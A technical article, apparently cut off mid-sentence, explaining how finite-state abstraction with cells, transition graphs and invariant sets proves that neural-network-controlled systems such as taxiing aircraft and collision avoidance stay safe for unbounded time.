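# Finite-state abstraction of neural feedback loops for proving safety over unbounded time

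## Neural feedback loops and safety for all time

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network that repeatedly computes the control input from the system's state. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. It may be an aircraft rolling down a runway, or one of two aircraft on converging courses. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "neural feedback system" and lists "neural network control systems" and "neural feedback loops" as other names.

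A loop is safe if it never reaches a state that its designers have ruled out, such as a position off the runway. Simulation cannot prove this, because the state variables take a continuum of values and simulations check only a finite number of encounters (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Finite-state abstraction is one way to prove it. The method divides the states into finitely many regions, determines which regions the loop can move to from each one under the network's commands, and searches the resulting graph for a path to an unsafe state. If there is no such path, the loop is safe for as long as it runs.

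### The loop as a map

Most analyses assume that the network reads the state at a fixed interval, called the control period, and issues a command that stays constant until the next reading. The control period is one second in the collision avoidance systems that Julian and Kochenderfer study.

Write x for the state, a list of numbers such as position and heading, and N(x) for the command that the network issues at x. Write f(x, u) for the state that the plant reaches one control period after x if the command u stays constant throughout. Putting the network in place gives the closed-loop map

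F(x) = f(x, N(x)),

which takes the state at one control step to the state at the next. A trajectory is a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ).

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) models a taxiing aircraft with two state variables, the distance p from the centre of the runway and the heading error θ. The aircraft rolls at 5 m/s and has 5 m between its front and back wheels. With a control period of one second and a steering angle φ, the next distance is p + 5 sin θ and the next heading error is θ + tan φ. If φ = N(p, θ), these two formulas define the closed-loop map. The real controller computes φ from a camera image, which also depends on factors other than p and θ, such as how much of a centreline dash the camera sees. Katz and colleagues represent these factors with two extra inputs, so one state has a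 set of possible next states. Wind or sensor error has the same effect. Everything below still holds if F(x) stands for that set and a trajectory may move to any member of it.

The map F leaves out what happens between two readings, so F would not show an aircraft leaving the runway and returning within one period. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, note that one can strengthen the requirement on the sampled states until it also covers the motion in between, for instance by enlarging the unsafe set by the distance the plant can travel in a period. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, drop the fixed period and let the network adjust its command continuously.

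### Safety for ever and safety up to a horizon

Let I be the set of initial states and U the set of unsafe ones. The loop is safe for all time if

xₜ is not in U, for every x₀ in I and every t = 0, 1, 2, …

It is safe up to a horizon T if the same holds for t = 0, 1, …, T.

Most current tools prove safety only up to a finite horizon. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues include the number of steps, T, in their definition of a neural feedback system, and their "avoid" property covers only steps 0 to T. CLIPPER, the algorithm in the later paper *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), unrolls the loop into a chain of T copies, each containing the network and the plant, and bounds the states that come out of each copy. The set of unsafe states may change from step to step, and the definition specifies it only for steps 0 to T. CLIPPER therefore can't check step T+1, because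 it has no copy of the loop to bound and no unsafe set to compare the states with.

A loop can be proved safe for a bounded number of steps and still become unsafe at the next one. Suppose that the plant adds the command to a single number x, so that f(x, u) = x + u, and that the controller computes N(x) = x² − x. Then F(x) = x². Let the initial states run from 0 to 1.01 and let every x ≥ 2 be unsafe. Squaring 1.01 six times gives about 1.89, so the loop is safe up to T = 6, and a tool could prove it. The seventh squaring gives about 3.57, which is unsafe. The six-step proof is still correct, but it establishes only that the states at steps 0 to 6 avoid U and does not restrict where F sends the states of step 6.

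Raising T still leaves later steps unproved, and each extra step adds another copy of the network to the computation. For some tasks, a proof over a limited time is enough. VerticalCAS, one of the two systems that Julian and Kochenderfer built, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and its state includes a countdown of at most 40 seconds to the moment when two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The proof can end at that moment, because it only needs to show that the aircraft are far enough apart vertically then. But when a controller must keep a machine inside its limits for as long as it is switched on, there is no fixed last step, so a finite computation must prove safety for infinitely many steps.

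### Cells and the transition graph

Replacing the exact set of reachable states with an over-approximation makes the computation finite. An over-approximation contains every state the system can reach, and possibly some that it cannot. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe, but if it does contain some, the result is inconclusive because the system may be unable to reach them.

To build an over-approximation that holds for all time, one first divides a bounded region of the state space into finitely many cells, usually axis-aligned boxes. One extra node, the outside cell, represents every state beyond the region, and the method treats it as unsafe. Reissig and colleagues use counterparts called "overflow symbols". In their example of a vehicle in a maze, 91,035 boxes cover two position coordinates and an angle, and four unbounded cells cover any position off the map. The angle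 needs no unbounded cell because it wraps around.

The transition graph has the cells as its nodes, including the outside cell. Its edges have to satisfy one condition:

*if any state of cell c can move into cell d in one step, the edge from c to d is present.*

Let F(c) be the set of all F(x) with x in c. The graph must contain the edge c → d whenever F(c) and d have a state in common. It may also contain edges that no real state follows, and in practice it does, because programs compute an enclosure of F(c) and draw an edge to every cell that the enclosure touches. The outside cell needs no outgoing edges, since a trajectory that reaches it already counts as a failure.

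A cell is initial if it contains a state of I, and unsafe if it contains a state of U or is the outside cell. A property of the graph alone is then enough to prove safety for all time.

**Theorem.** If no path in the transition graph leads from an initial cell to an unsafe cell, the loop is safe for all time.

**Proof.** Take any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … that starts in I. The claim is that a path c₀ → c₁ → c₂ → … shadows it, meaning that xₜ lies in cₜ at every step, unless and until the path enters the outside cell. For t = 0, let c₀ be a cell that contains x₀; it is an initial cell. Now suppose that the path has followed the trajectory as far as xₜ in cₜ. The next state xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) belongs to F(cₜ). The cells together with the outside cell cover the whole state space, so xₜ₊₁ also lies in some cell d. Hence F(cₜ) and d share a state, the edge cₜ → d is present, and d can serve as cₜ₊₁.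 By induction the path continues for as long as the trajectory does, or ends in the outside cell. If the trajectory ever entered U, the path would by then have reached an unsafe cell, and by assumption no path does. ∎

Neighbouring boxes may share a face, and a state on that face lies in both. The edge condition requires edges to both boxes, so the proof works with either one.

The induction holds for any number of steps, whereas a proof over T copies of the loop covers only T steps. A trajectory may be infinitely long and never repeat a state, but the corresponding path in the graph moves among finitely many nodes. With n nodes, every reachable cell can be reached by a path of at most n − 1 edges, so an ordinary graph search finds all the reachable cells and stops.

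The theorem is about F, so its conclusion applies to the real machine only to the extent that F describes that machine accurately. Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee holds on the condition that the aircraft stay within the accelerations and turn rates that the model assumes. Katz and colleagues' guarantee covers the images that their camera model can generate, and they separately measure how closely those images match real ones.

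### Invariant sets

A set of states S is invariant if F(x) is in S whenever x is in S, which means the real system never leaves S once inside. Finding an invariant set that contains I and avoids U is enough to prove safety for all time. In the squaring example, the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant, so a loop that starts there never reaches 2.

The transition graph yields invariant sets. Call a set of cells closed if no edge leads from a cell in the set to a cell not in it. Let K be a closed set that does not include the outside cell, and let S be the union of the cells in K. Any x in S lies in some cell c of K, and F(x) lies in some cell d. By the edge condition, the graph contains c → d. Since K is closed, d belongs to K, so F(x) is in S. Therefore S is invariant.

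The initial cells and all cells reachable from them form a closed set, because every successor of a reachable cell is also reachable. If the search finds no unsafe cell, it therefore produces a concrete invariant set as a list of cells. A second program can check this list one cell at a time without repeating the search.

One can also find an invariant set without a graph. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes certificates, which are functions of the state whose properties imply the requirement. For invariance, a function might be positive on a candidate set and stay positive after one application of the transition map from any state in that set. Certificates avoid the large number of cells, but someone has to find the function. The search over cells is mechanical, though it can find only invariant sets that are unions of the given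 cells.

### Why a path to danger proves nothing

The converse of the theorem is false: a path to an unsafe cell does not mean that the loop is unsafe. Take F(x) = x² again, with x ≥ 2 unsafe, and let the initial states be −1 ≤ x < 0. Divide the region into three cells, [−1, 0), [0, 2) and the unsafe [2, 4), where a round bracket marks an end point that the cell leaves out. The first cell maps into (0, 1], which gives an edge to [0, 2). The middle cell maps onto [0, 4), which gives it an edge to itself and one to [2, 4). So the graph contains the path

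[−1, 0) → [0, 2) → [2, 4),

and the search reports a route to danger. No real trajectory takes it. Every trajectory from the first cell lands between 0 and 1 and stays there. Both edges are nevertheless real: −0.5 moves to 0.25, and 1.5 moves to 2.25. The trouble is that the states which arrive in the middle cell are not the ones which leave it for the unsafe cell, and the graph keeps no record of where inside a cell a trajectory has arrived. This is a spurious path, a path that no single real trajectory follows.

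In this case, a finer division is enough to prove safety. If the middle cell is split into [0, 1] and (1, 2), the initial cell leads only to [0, 1], which leads only to itself. The initial cell and [0, 1] therefore form a closed set, so the loop is safe for all time.

A single edge can also be false, in which case it is called a spurious transition. Suppose the program that bounds the next states is slightly loose and encloses the image of [0, 1] in [0, 1.2]. The graph then gains an edge from [0, 1] to (1, 2), although no state in [0, 1] can follow it. Because (1, 2) leads to [2, 4), the proof fails.

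The analysis can therefore prove that a cell is safe, but not that it is unsafe. Katz and colleagues give each cell the value 1 if the graph contains a path from it to an unsafe cell and 0 if not. A cell with value 0 is guaranteed safe, while for a cell with value 1 they call the analysis inconclusive. To prove that a loop is unsafe, one has to find a starting state and follow its trajectory into U.

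### Origin in model checking and symbolic control

The graph and the search come from model checking, a technique for verifying hardware and software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the standard model, a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation specifying which states can follow each state under each action, the initial states, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. Requirements are formulas of temporal logic, in which "always" means that something holds now and at every later step, so safety for all time is written "always not unsafe". A model checker explores every execution of the finite model and either confirms that the formula holds or returns an execution that violates it.

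A plant has uncountably many states, so a model checker generally cannot analyze it directly. Symbolic control replaces the plant with a finite model that is provably related to it. *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems* (Tabuada, 2009) systematically describes which systems admit such models and the relations, simulation and bisimulation, that let us transfer results from the finite model to the original system.

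Much of this work aimed to construct a controller. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) summarises the procedure, which is to build the finite abstraction, solve a two-player game on its graph, and turn the winning strategy into a controller for the real plant.

The second player represents the uncertainty about which successor cell the plant will enter. As *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* also notes, the strategy carries over to the plant only if a suitable relation connects the abstraction to the plant.

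Reissig and colleagues introduced the feedback refinement relation, which suits cells best. Earlier relations required only that, for each real move, *some* cell containing the new state be a successor in the graph. The resulting controllers could need the exact state of the plant and could contain the whole abstraction, with perhaps millions of states and billions of transitions. A feedback refinement relation requires that every command the graph allows in a cell be possible at every real state in that cell, and that *every* cell containing a possible next state after such a command be a successor. For ordinary cells, the second requirement is the edge condition above, stated separately for each command. Reissig and colleagues proved that the finite model then reproduces all behaviour of the real closed loop, including infinite sequences, and that no weaker relation guarantees this for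 every controller that reads only the cell.

Cells have been used for neural controllers since about 2019. In March of that year, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined bounds on a network's output with bounds on the plant to over-approximate the reachable states over multiple steps. Julian and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance paper followed in December. For VerticalCAS, nine small networks replaced a table of advisories and cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. Their advisory matched the table's only 94.9% of the time, which helps explain the demand for proofs. By 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues were building an explicit "cell abstraction graph" for the taxiing aircraft to reason about infinitely long executions.

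Verifying a given network is simpler than symbolic control in one respect, because the strategy is already fixed and the game reduces to a search. It is harder in another, because the network's command depends on the exact state and may differ at every point of a cell, whereas a static symbolic controller takes only the cell as input and can issue one command for all the states in it. Katz and colleagues therefore have to bound the commands the network can produce in a cell before they can compute where the system can go from that cell.

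## Dividing the state space into cells

The theorem holds for any finite collection of cells that, together with the outside cell, covers the state space. The cells can have any shape or size and may overlap. But the choice of cells affects whether the proof succeeds and how easily a program can compute the edges.

### The uniform grid

The simplest choice is a uniform grid. For each state variable xᵢ, one picks a lower limit lᵢ, an upper limit uᵢ and a number of bins kᵢ. Each bin has width wᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/kᵢ, and a cell is the box formed by taking one bin from each variable. The state x lies in bin number

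jᵢ = 1 + ⌊(xᵢ − lᵢ)/wᵢ⌋

of variable i, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To find the cells that a computed box touches, a program applies this formula to the two ends of the box in each dimension, without checking every cell in turn. The price is the number of cells, k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ, which rises steeply with the number of variables.

The taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline changes from p to p + 5 sin θ in one step. Suppose the grid ends at the side of the runway, 10 m from the centreline. From the cell with p between 9 and 10 m and θ between 10° and 12°, the next p lies between 9 + 5 sin 10° ≈ 9.87 m and 10 + 5 sin 12° ≈ 11.04 m. The cell therefore has an edge to the outside cell whatever the network does, since the steering angle affects only the heading in this step. That edge reflects a real danger, but if the grid also ended at a heading error of 12°, every state from which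 the network steers past 12° would lead to the outside cell too, even if the aircraft could recover. The grid therefore has to include any harmless state the loop may visit.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) study a robot in a walled workspace and count the walls as obstacles. They define the closed loop as a map from a bounded state space into itself, which assumes that state variables other than position, such as speed, never leave their limits. With an outside cell, the graph search checks that assumption.

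Neighbouring cells must meet without gaps. Sun and colleagues use half-open bins, which include their lower end but not their upper end, so every state lies in exactly one bin. Closed boxes that share faces work equally well under the edge condition. Treating half-open bins as closed in a program is also sound, because this can only add edges.

A cell that straddles the boundary of the unsafe set must count as unsafe, even if most of it is safe. For example, if the runway ends at 10 m and the bins are 1.5 m wide, starting from the centreline, the bin from 9 to 10.5 m is unsafe, so the analysis treats the last metre of the runway as unsafe too. Placing a bin boundary at 10 m avoids this loss. If the unsafe set has a slanted or curved boundary, no finite grid of boxes fits it exactly, and smaller cells only reduce the loss. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network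 Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, give each obstacle its own node and fill the rest of the space with boxes. The fit is exact only if the obstacles consist of boxes.

### Adding modes to cells

State variables that take only a few values do not need binning. Each combination of their values is a mode, and each node of the graph becomes a pair (c, q) of a cell c and a mode q. The graph must have an edge from (c, q) to (d, q′) whenever some state in c with mode q can move into d with mode q′. The earlier proof still applies, with the pair (x, q) as the state.

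A previous command is one such variable. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) study a car that follows another car. Every 0.1 s, a network outputs an acceleration of −1 or +1 m/s², and the car's speed then changes according to the acceleration output at the previous step. If the nodes recorded only distances and speeds, the graph would have to allow for both accelerations at every node. With the acceleration as a mode, the speed always falls by 0.1 m/s per step in the braking mode and rises by 0.1 m/s in the accelerating mode. The network's new command determines only the next mode, so if the network brakes everywhere in a cell, all edges from that cell lead to the braking mode. Bacci and colleagues treat the acceleration as another real variable, but it would work equally well as a mode.

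A countdown keeps the graph free of cycles. In VerticalCAS, the 40-second countdown can take 41 whole-number values, and every edge leads from one value to the next lower one, so no path has more than 40 edges.

Modes can also record history that the requirement depends on. Manganaris and colleagues describe automata, finite-state machines that change state as events occur and so track a robot's progress through a task. Suppose a robot must not enter room B before visiting room A. A mode with two values, "A visited" and "A not visited", turns this into an ordinary safety question, in which a node is unsafe if its cell touches B and its mode is "A not visited".

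### Non-uniform grids and trees

Small cells are most useful where the plant moves slowly or is close to danger. If a taxiing aircraft keeps its heading error within 1°, it moves sideways by at most 5 sin 1° ≈ 0.09 m per step. With bins 1 m wide, the cell from 8 to 9 m still has an edge to the cell from 9 to 10 m, because an aircraft at 8.95 m can cross the boundary. A path in the graph can therefore move outward by a whole bin at every step. If the network takes three steps to turn the aircraft back, the graph allows a drift of 3 m, while the aircraft drifts at most 0.26 m. Bins of 0.1 m reduce the drift in the graph to 0.3 m. Near the unsafe set, small cells also reduce the safe area lost to cells that straddle its boundary.

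A non-uniform grid has bins of different widths, but each cut runs through the whole region, so narrow bins near the runway's edge apply at every heading, even where they don't help. A tree avoids this by splitting one box at a time. Its root is the whole region, each branching point splits a box in two at a chosen value of one variable, and the unsplit boxes are the cells. To find the cell containing a state, a program starts at the root and makes one comparison at each branching point to choose a branch. To find all the cells that a given box touches, it follows both branches wherever that box crosses a split.

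Suppose a square region needs cells an eighth of its width in one corner only. A uniform grid uses 64 cells. A non-uniform grid with cuts at 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 along each side uses 16. A tree that quarters the square, then the quarter in that corner, then the smaller quarter in the same corner, uses 10. Splitting one cell of a tree leaves the others intact, which is convenient when a proof fails and some cells need to be smaller.

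An analysis can fix the cell sizes beforehand or adjust them as it runs. Sun and Shoukry, who train networks to suit a given set of cells, fix the sizes in advance and experiment with uniform and non-uniform divisions. They point out that their procedure could use adaptive methods directly.

### Cells that follow a LiDAR sensor

Boxes are poorly suited to controllers that use a sensor whose response changes abruptly. Sun and colleagues study a robot with a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of N evenly spaced laser beams. The network receives the horizontal and vertical components of each distance. The workspace is a polygon with polygonal obstacles, and the plant is linear, with next state Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. The scanner's heading stays fixed, as on a quadrotor that moves without turning.

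Let z be the robot's position and e the direction of a beam. If the beam hits a wall on the line n·y = b, the distance r that it measures satisfies n·(z + re) = b, so

r = (b − n·z)/(n·e).

Since n, b and e are constants, r is an affine function of z, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The formula holds as long as the beam hits the same wall. When the robot passes an obstacle's corner, the beam may suddenly hit a wall farther away, which changes both the formula and the reading.

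Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace along the lines where such changes can occur. For every corner and every beam direction, they trace a line backwards from the corner until it meets an obstacle or an outer wall. When the robot is on this line, the beam points at the corner. These lines and the walls cut the workspace into polygons. Each beam hits the same wall from every position inside a polygon, so all the readings are affine in the robot's position there. They divide the other state variables into half-open bins, so a cell is a polygon combined with one bin for each of these variables.

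With 8 corners and 8 beams, the program found 111 polygons in 0.015 s. With 12 corners and 298 beams, more than the roughly 270 angles of a real scanner, it found 142,487 in 87 s. Sun and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of beams and corners, but the growth they measured looks quadratic. At 12 corners, increasing the number of beams 2.5-fold, from 120 to 298, multiplies the number of polygons by 6.1. Quadratic growth is also expected from geometry, because M line segments in a plane can cross at most M(M − 1)/2 times.

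The next step is to decide whether the robot can move from one cell to another. The sensor and the plant contribute only linear equations, so the network is the difficult part. Each of its ReLU neurons outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is affine, and a convex program can determine whether any state in the first cell reaches the second. But a network with M neurons has 2ᴹ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

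Sun and colleagues search these combinations with a solver called SATEX, in which a Boolean solver picks a combination and a convex solver tests it against the sensor, the network, the plant and the two cells. If the test fails, the convex solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which rules out every other combination with the same conflict. The program starts with all edges present and removes an edge only when the solver has eliminated every combination, so an unfinished check can leave an extra edge, but the graph remains sound. To save work, the program first tests moves into groups of cells. If no move into a group is possible, it removes all the edges to that group at once.

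Preprocessing, which finds the combinations that can occur in each polygon, matters even more. In one polygon, a network with 32 neurons could produce only 11 of its 4.3 billion combinations, and finding them took 2.8 s on a 2.5 GHz laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. Deeper networks took much longer. With 102 neurons, preprocessing took 43 s for one hidden layer and 293 s for two, while a network with three hidden layers took 3.5 hours even though it had only 62 neurons.

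After preprocessing, Sun and colleagues completed the transition test on all 17 networks they tried, in at most 194 s and usually under 20 s. Without preprocessing, 14 of the 17 tests ran past the one-hour limit. These times exclude the preprocessing itself, which the program must repeat for each polygon. For a network with 82 neurons, preprocessing averaged 124 s per polygon over eight polygons. At that rate, 111 polygons would take about four hours and 142,487 would take more than 200 days. The second figure is probably too high, because smaller polygons tend to allow fewer combinations, but a realistic scanner is still a serious problem for the method.

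The resulting theorem covers every future time step, but the 2018 paper measures the stages separately and reports no safe set for a complete example. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge in the conference version, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2019), that they do not analyse the solver's rounding errors.

The approach needs a formula for the sensor. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identifies the lack of such a formula for a camera as a central challenge in verifying an aircraft's landing system. Noise in the plant is another difficulty. Gaussian noise can in principle push a robot into any cell, so a graph that records only possible moves would be useless. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reuses the encoding for a robot subject to such noise, but gives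 each edge an upper bound on the probability of that move. It bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state only up to a chosen horizon.

### Cells created during the search

A program can also create cells only in regions the loop may reach. Bacci and colleagues start from the initial set X₀ and compute sets X₁, X₂, … such that each Xₜ₊₁ contains every state that can follow a state in Xₜ. Each set is a union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. The faces may point only in a fixed set of directions, called the template.

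Given a set X and a template Δ, the template polyhedron of X consists of all x for which

δ·x ≤ max { δ·y : y in X }, for every δ in Δ.

Using the positive and negative directions along each axis gives the smallest box around X. Adding directions for the sums and differences of pairs of variables gives an octagon.

The networks in this method choose from a finite list of actions by taking the largest output. For each polyhedron, action and direction δ, the method maximises δ·x′ over the next states x′ that can be reached from the polyhedron when the network chooses that action. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if not. Together with a large constant M, this variable switches the neuron's constraints on and off. Sun and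 colleagues avoided this encoding because it can cause numerical instability.

If the plant is non-linear, the program divides the ranges of the variables in the non-linear equations into small intervals and computes an interval of possible results for each combination. So the method still uses a grid, but only for those variables.

The search succeeds at step k if X₀, …, Xₖ contain no unsafe state and Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀, …, Xₖ₋₁. That union is then an invariant set, because states in each set move into the next, and those in Xₖ₋₁ move into Xₖ, which lies inside the union. The polyhedra serve as the cells, and no outside cell is needed because no trajectory leaves them. If a set contains an unsafe state, the search stops without an answer. It may also run forever, adding new polyhedra at every step.

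Whether the computation stops depends heavily on the template, which the user designs for each problem. In the car-following problem, the car ahead drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the loop is unsafe if the distance between the cars falls to zero. Boxes bound the two positions separately. A box with the front car between 100 and 110 m and the rear car between 80 and 105 m includes states where the cars collide, even if they are actually always 10 m apart. Octagons also bound the difference between the positions, which removes the false collisions, but they still bound the positions themselves. The front car advances 2.8 m per step, so the sets keep moving along the road and never fit inside earlier ones.

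Bacci and colleagues designed a template that bounds the distance between the two cars, their difference in speed, the front car's speed and the rear car's acceleration, but leaves the absolute positions free. The polyhedra therefore stretch along the whole road, so the search can finish. A fixed grid should likewise use the distance as a variable instead of the two positions, which grow without limit. For cart-pole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the template bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity and leaves the cart's position free.

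They tested networks with two hidden layers and allowed 300 s per network. Each layer had 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other problems. In the bouncing-ball problem, the network must keep a ball bouncing by occasionally hitting it downwards. In cart-pole, the loop is unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 12°. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs, all of which hold for unbounded time.

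| Problem | Template | Networks proved safe | Average steps to an invariant set | Average polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Car following, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Car following, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
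| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

A network without a proof may still be safe, because the proof may have failed only because the template is too coarse or the search needs more than 300 s. The drop from 20 to 5 therefore does not establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a few of the networks remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong.

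### What each division assumes

The uniform grid and the tree make the fewest assumptions, but they need a bounded region. They work with any plant and any network for which a program can enclose the next states of a box. Tighter enclosures produce fewer false edges.

The LiDAR division requires a linear plant (or one that a change of variables makes linear), an exact map of the obstacles, a fixed heading, noise-free readings and a ReLU network. These assumptions let the solver treat the sensor, plant and network exactly, apart from rounding errors. Moving an obstacle changes the polygons, so the affected parts of the analysis must be redone.

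The template-polyhedra method also requires a ReLU network that chooses from a finite list of actions, whereas the LiDAR robot's network can output any command. It works with linear, piecewise linear and non-linear plants and allows bounded errors in both the plant and the sensors, but someone must understand the plant well enough to choose the directions. Its proof covers one initial set, while a graph over the whole region can identify every cell from which the loop is provably safe.

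## Computing which cells can follow which

After the cells are chosen, a program has to compute a set containing every possible next state from each cell. Most methods first bound the commands that the network can issue in the cell, then the states that the plant can reach from the cell under those commands. The first bound must include every command that can occur, because missing one can make the proof wrong, but extra commands may prevent the proof from succeeding.

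### Which commands the network can issue

Many control networks score each command on a short list and issue the command with the highest score. For such a network, Julian and Kochenderfer use a verifier to check, for each cell and command, whether any state in the cell gives that command the highest score. The verifier either finds such a state or proves that none exists. The commands it cannot rule out form the cell's command set, and the analysis then assumes that the network may issue any of them at any state in the cell.

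Sampling cannot replace the verifier. When Julian and Kochenderfer sampled 100 random states in each of the 341,523 cells of the mountain car problem, a small test case, they missed one command in one cell.

Exact solvers, including the LiDAR robot's, search over which ReLU neurons are active. Reluplex, the solver in the March 2019 study, does this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The answer is exact apart from rounding, but the number of combinations can double with every neuron whose input changes sign inside the cell. Smaller cells tend to have fewer such neurons, so many small queries may take no longer than a few large ones.

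Bound propagation gives up some accuracy for speed. Its simplest form pushes intervals through the network layer by layer. Take a network with one input and two neurons,

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts N(x) between −1 and 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is too wide because it includes the case where the first neuron is at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which cannot happen because both depend on the same x.

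Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input y can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the first neuron is always active and equals x + 1 exactly. The second lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines gives

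(x + 1)/2 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

With α = 1, the bounds on N are 0 and 1, its true range, while α = 0 raises the upper bound to 2. In a deep network, the program starts at the output and substitutes lines backwards, one layer at a time, until only the state remains in the expression. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of one gradient computation.

If the bounds are too loose to settle a query, alpha-beta-CROWN splits the box and bounds each piece separately. The lines fit better on smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. To rule out a command, the program has to show that at every state in the box some other command scores higher, though that other command may differ from piece to piece. If time runs out before the program has covered every piece, the command must stay in the set.

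Li and colleagues argue that exact solvers usually scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware. Bounds combined with splitting were also faster in Julian and Kochenderfer's timings, even on a single processor. On the mountain car, Reluplex took 57,360 s, while ReluVal, which propagates symbolic intervals and splits the box where necessary, took 73 s. Both tools are complete, so they settle every query given enough time.

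A network may also output a number, such as the taxiing aircraft's steering angle. The program then needs either an interval containing every command the network can output for states in the cell, or two linear functions of the state that bound the command from below and above. The interval is simpler to use, but the linear bounds record how the command changes across the cell, for example that the steering angle is larger where the heading error is larger.

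### Where the plant can go

The next computation takes the ranges of the state and the command and encloses the plant's next states. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number in the plant's equations with a range. In VerticalCAS, let h be the other aircraft's altitude minus one's own, v one's own climb rate in feet per second, and a the pilot's acceleration. If the other aircraft flies level, then one second later

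h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

Suppose a cell covers h from 200 to 205 ft and v from 0 to 2 ft/s, and the advisory is to descend. The pilot accelerates at between −g/3 and −g/4, or −10.73 and −8.05 ft/s². Then h′ lies between 202.0 and 210.4 ft, and v′ between −10.73 and −6.05 ft/s.

This box includes states that the aircraft cannot reach. In the corner with h′ = 210.4 and v′ = −6.05, the pilot would have to accelerate as hard as possible for the first equation and as gently as possible for the second. In their December paper, Julian and Kochenderfer remove such corners by adding the two equations in a way that cancels a:

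2h′ + v′ = 2h − v.

In the example, the right-hand side lies between 398 and 410, but 2h′ + v′ ≈ 414.7 at the false corner. The extra pair of inequalities therefore excludes that corner and turns the box into a hexagon.

The choice of coordinates also affects the bounds. In HorizontalCAS, their system for issuing turn advisories, Julian and Kochenderfer originally described the other aircraft by its distance and bearing. They later trained new networks with Cartesian positions as inputs because the equations of motion in the original coordinates gave such loose bounds.

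If the plant is monotone, meaning that each next-state variable only rises or only falls as any one input rises, one can find the extremes without interval arithmetic. The taxiing aircraft's next distance, p + 5 sin θ, rises with both p and θ for any heading error between −90° and 90°. Its smallest value in a cell is at the corner where both are smallest, and its largest is at the opposite corner. In the cell used earlier, with p between 9 and 10 m and θ between 10° and 12°, the next distance ranges from 9.87 to 11.04 m. If the network steers between −5° and −3° in this cell, then by the same reasoning the next heading error is between 5.0° and 9.0°. Where a variable rises in one part of the cell and falls in another, the extreme may lie in the interior, so checking only the corners is no longer sound.

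A cruder method needs only one simulation and one constant. The Lipschitz constant L of the plant bounds how much two next states can differ:

‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the largest difference in any variable. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, simulate one step from the centre of the cell and draw a ball around the result. Its radius is L times the cell radius, which is half the cell's longest side. In this norm, the ball is a cube. If the command can vary as well, they add a second constant times half the width of the command range.

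The result depends heavily on the units. With distance in metres and heading in radians, the taxiing aircraft has L = 6, because an error of 1 in each variable can change the next distance by 1 + 5. The cell above has radius 0.5, so the ball has radius 3. This ball is too large to be useful, since it puts the next distance between 7.5 and 13.5 m and allows a heading error of 3 radians, or 172°. With heading in units of 2° instead, the cell has equal sides, L falls to about 1.17, and the ball gives a distance of 9.87 to 11.04 m, the same range as the corners give.

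Zonotopes can follow slanted sets that boxes cannot. A zonotope consists of all the points

c + s₁g₁ + … + sₘgₘ, with each sᵢ between −1 and 1,

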